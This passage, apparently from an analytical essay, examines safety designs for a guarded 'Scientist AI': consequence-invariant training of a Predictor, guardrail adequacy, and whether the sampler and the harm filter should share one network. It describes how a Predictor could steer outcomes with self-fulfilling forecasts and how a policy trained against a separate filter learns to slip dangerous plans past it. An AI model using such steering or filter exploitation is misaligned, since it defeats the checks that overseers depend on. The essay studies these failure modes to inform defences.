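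Cohen and colleagues couldn't test the imitator because no one has a practical version of it. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate the plausible set, but they are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant possibilities. They also accept that staying close to human behaviour limits what a system can achieve, and aim for performance that is "non-catastrophic" and "decently-superhuman".

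### Training without regard to consequences

Neither the cautious filter nor the pessimistic imitator controls how developers train the network that approximates the posterior. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues propose two rules for this:

- The training objective must have its minimum only where the Predictor matches the posterior exactly.
- Developers must not reward, penalize or select a Predictor because of the consequences of releasing its answers. This applies to the objective, to each update of the network and to the choice between saved versions.

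Developers can train the Predictor to forecast the effects of its answers, but they can't choose between versions based on the outcomes their answers lead to, even to make those outcomes safer. If they later observe the effects of its answers, they can use those observations only as data for another training run. They also can't start from an ordinary language model, because the Predictor may learn only from data that distinguish what people said from what is known to be true.

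Bengio and colleagues make the second rule precise with a property called consequence-invariance. It concerns relabellings of possible futures that leave the past and all the prior probabilities unchanged. Training has this property if it treats a Predictor and its relabelled version the same way, so it can't favour one future over an equivalent one.

Their example is a number that moves one step left or right at a time. If the system forecasts a probability between 25% and 75% for a step to the right, that becomes the real probability, so a Predictor could steer the number with accurate forecasts. Swapping left and right changes nothing else in this world, so a consequence-invariant Predictor can't steer towards +5 from both sides, because it would have to steer equally towards −5. It could still steer towards zero, which stays the same when left and right are swapped. The paper acknowledges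 this limitation and adds that the protection depends on how many such symmetries a real situation has.

The posterior itself is consequence-invariant. But the proof holds for any prior, including one that gives most of its weight to malign hypotheses, so consequence invariance doesn't limit how much weight those hypotheses get. Bengio and colleagues accept that it provides neutrality only to the extent that the prior is even.

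Their other assumptions don't set a limit either:

- Some correct causal model exists in the language, and every model has some prior weight. This ensures that the truth has some weight, but dangerous models can have more.
- The data become more informative as they accumulate, and nobody has selected them to cause harm. This helps evidence refute false theories, but a finite dataset may leave many of them standing.
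- Questions about harm make up a minimum share of the training. This brings the Predictor closer to the posterior on those questions, whatever the posterior is.
- Future events follow causal mechanisms that also operated in the past.

The last assumption comes closest to limiting dangerous theories. It excludes a theory with one law for every chemical leak so far and a separate law for leaks from tomorrow onwards. But it allows a theory in which a single mechanism makes leaks harmful below 60°C and harmless above it, although no leak has yet happened above 60°C. That mechanism would cover past and future leaks, but the data would have tested it only below 60°C. Designers can't forbid mechanisms that depend on conditions, because true theories need them too.

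The paper's main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, including one that gives a malicious-agent explanation more weight than the posterior does. It doesn't limit the weight that the posterior itself gives to a dangerous theory. An appendix gives a geometric reason to expect dangerous Predictors to be rare.

Suppose the Predictor's errors involve a million independent quantities, of which 10,000 matter for some harm, and that the errors point in a random direction. On average, 1% of the total squared error then falls on those 10,000. By the paper's formula, the chance that at least 10% falls on them is below 10⁻³¹⁰⁰⁰. But a real network's errors need not point in random directions. Bengio and colleagues warn that the advantage can disappear if harmful errors lie in directions where the network can change a lot with little effect on its loss.

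They also propose a test of the claim that dangerous networks are rare. Researchers could train many networks from different random starting points and search for dangerous ones among those with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none would not prove it.

Even if training succeeded perfectly, the system's safety would depend on guardrail adequacy, the assumption that the exact posterior is a good enough basis for the filter. Suppose an action has a 50% risk of harm and the filter's threshold is 1%. The filter will block the action if theories that predict the risk correctly hold at least 2% of the posterior, even if all the others predict no risk. This requirement is far easier to meet than a quantilizer's one in 10 million.

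Guardrail adequacy is harder to achieve when the true risk is close to the threshold. If the true risk is 1.1%, putting only about 9% of the posterior on theories that predict no risk can lower the estimate to the threshold. Assumptions in the question can also give these theories more weight. Guardrail adequacy is plausible for large and obvious risks, but it needs a separate argument for unfamiliar ones.

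### When the sampler and the filter make the same mistakes

A filter's miss rate depends on which dangerous plans it checks. In the Scientist AI, the sampler and the filter rely on the same posterior, so they may share its mistakes. If a false theory implies that a poisonous gas is harmless, the sampler may propose plans that release the gas, and the filter may accept them for the same reason.

Suppose such plans make up half of the dangerous proposals and the filter misses all of them, while it misses 1% of the others. The overall miss rate is then 50.5%, and about 1 in 1,900 accepted plans is dangerous instead of 1 in 95,000. A test with dangerous plans from other sources might still show a miss rate of 1%. Adding another filter would help only if it made different mistakes. Two independent filters that each miss 1% would together miss one in 10,000, but two with the same blind spot could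 still miss 1%.

Averaging reduces this problem when the false theory has little weight. If the sampler follows a theory with 0.1% of the posterior, the filter's evaluation of the resulting plan still depends mainly on the other 99.9%. Most misses should occur where a false theory dominates the posterior, or where the trained network makes the same error in writing and checking plans. For example, if the Explainer never generates the hypothesis that a tank might contain peroxide, the system could overlook the danger at both stages.

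Bengio nevertheless prefers one network for both the policy and the filter, because a separate policy could learn to exploit the filter's mistakes. Suppose a separate filter misses 0.1% of dangerous plans, and a policy tries 10,000 such plans during training. About ten get through, and if they earn high rewards, the policy learns to propose similar plans. The filter could then miss nearly every dangerous plan the policy proposes, even though it would still catch 99.9% of the original ones.

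When the same network makes proposals and checks them, anything it has learned about danger can affect both, so there should be no gap between two networks for training to exploit. Bengio also told 80,000 Hours that the design starts from a predictor trained without reinforcement learning, which removes one source of pressure to find such gaps.

This is a good reply to the worry about a policy that learns to defeat its filter, but it doesn't help with accidental errors that affect both the policy and the filter, or stop an outside program from searching through many plans for one that the network wrongly rates as safe. A shared network seems better if developers train the policy hard to achieve results. If the system only samples mildly and no one trains it against the filter, a separate filter seems better, because its errors are more likely to differ from the policy's. The 2026 paper also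 allows for separate systems, since its scaffold can use the Predictor to check proposals from an untrusted agent.

Using the highest plausible estimate of harm instead of the average would protect against a false theory that dominates the posterior, as long as some plausible theory still predicted the harm. But if training never taught the network to produce a theory that predicts the harm, combining other theories more cautiously won't supply the missing prediction.
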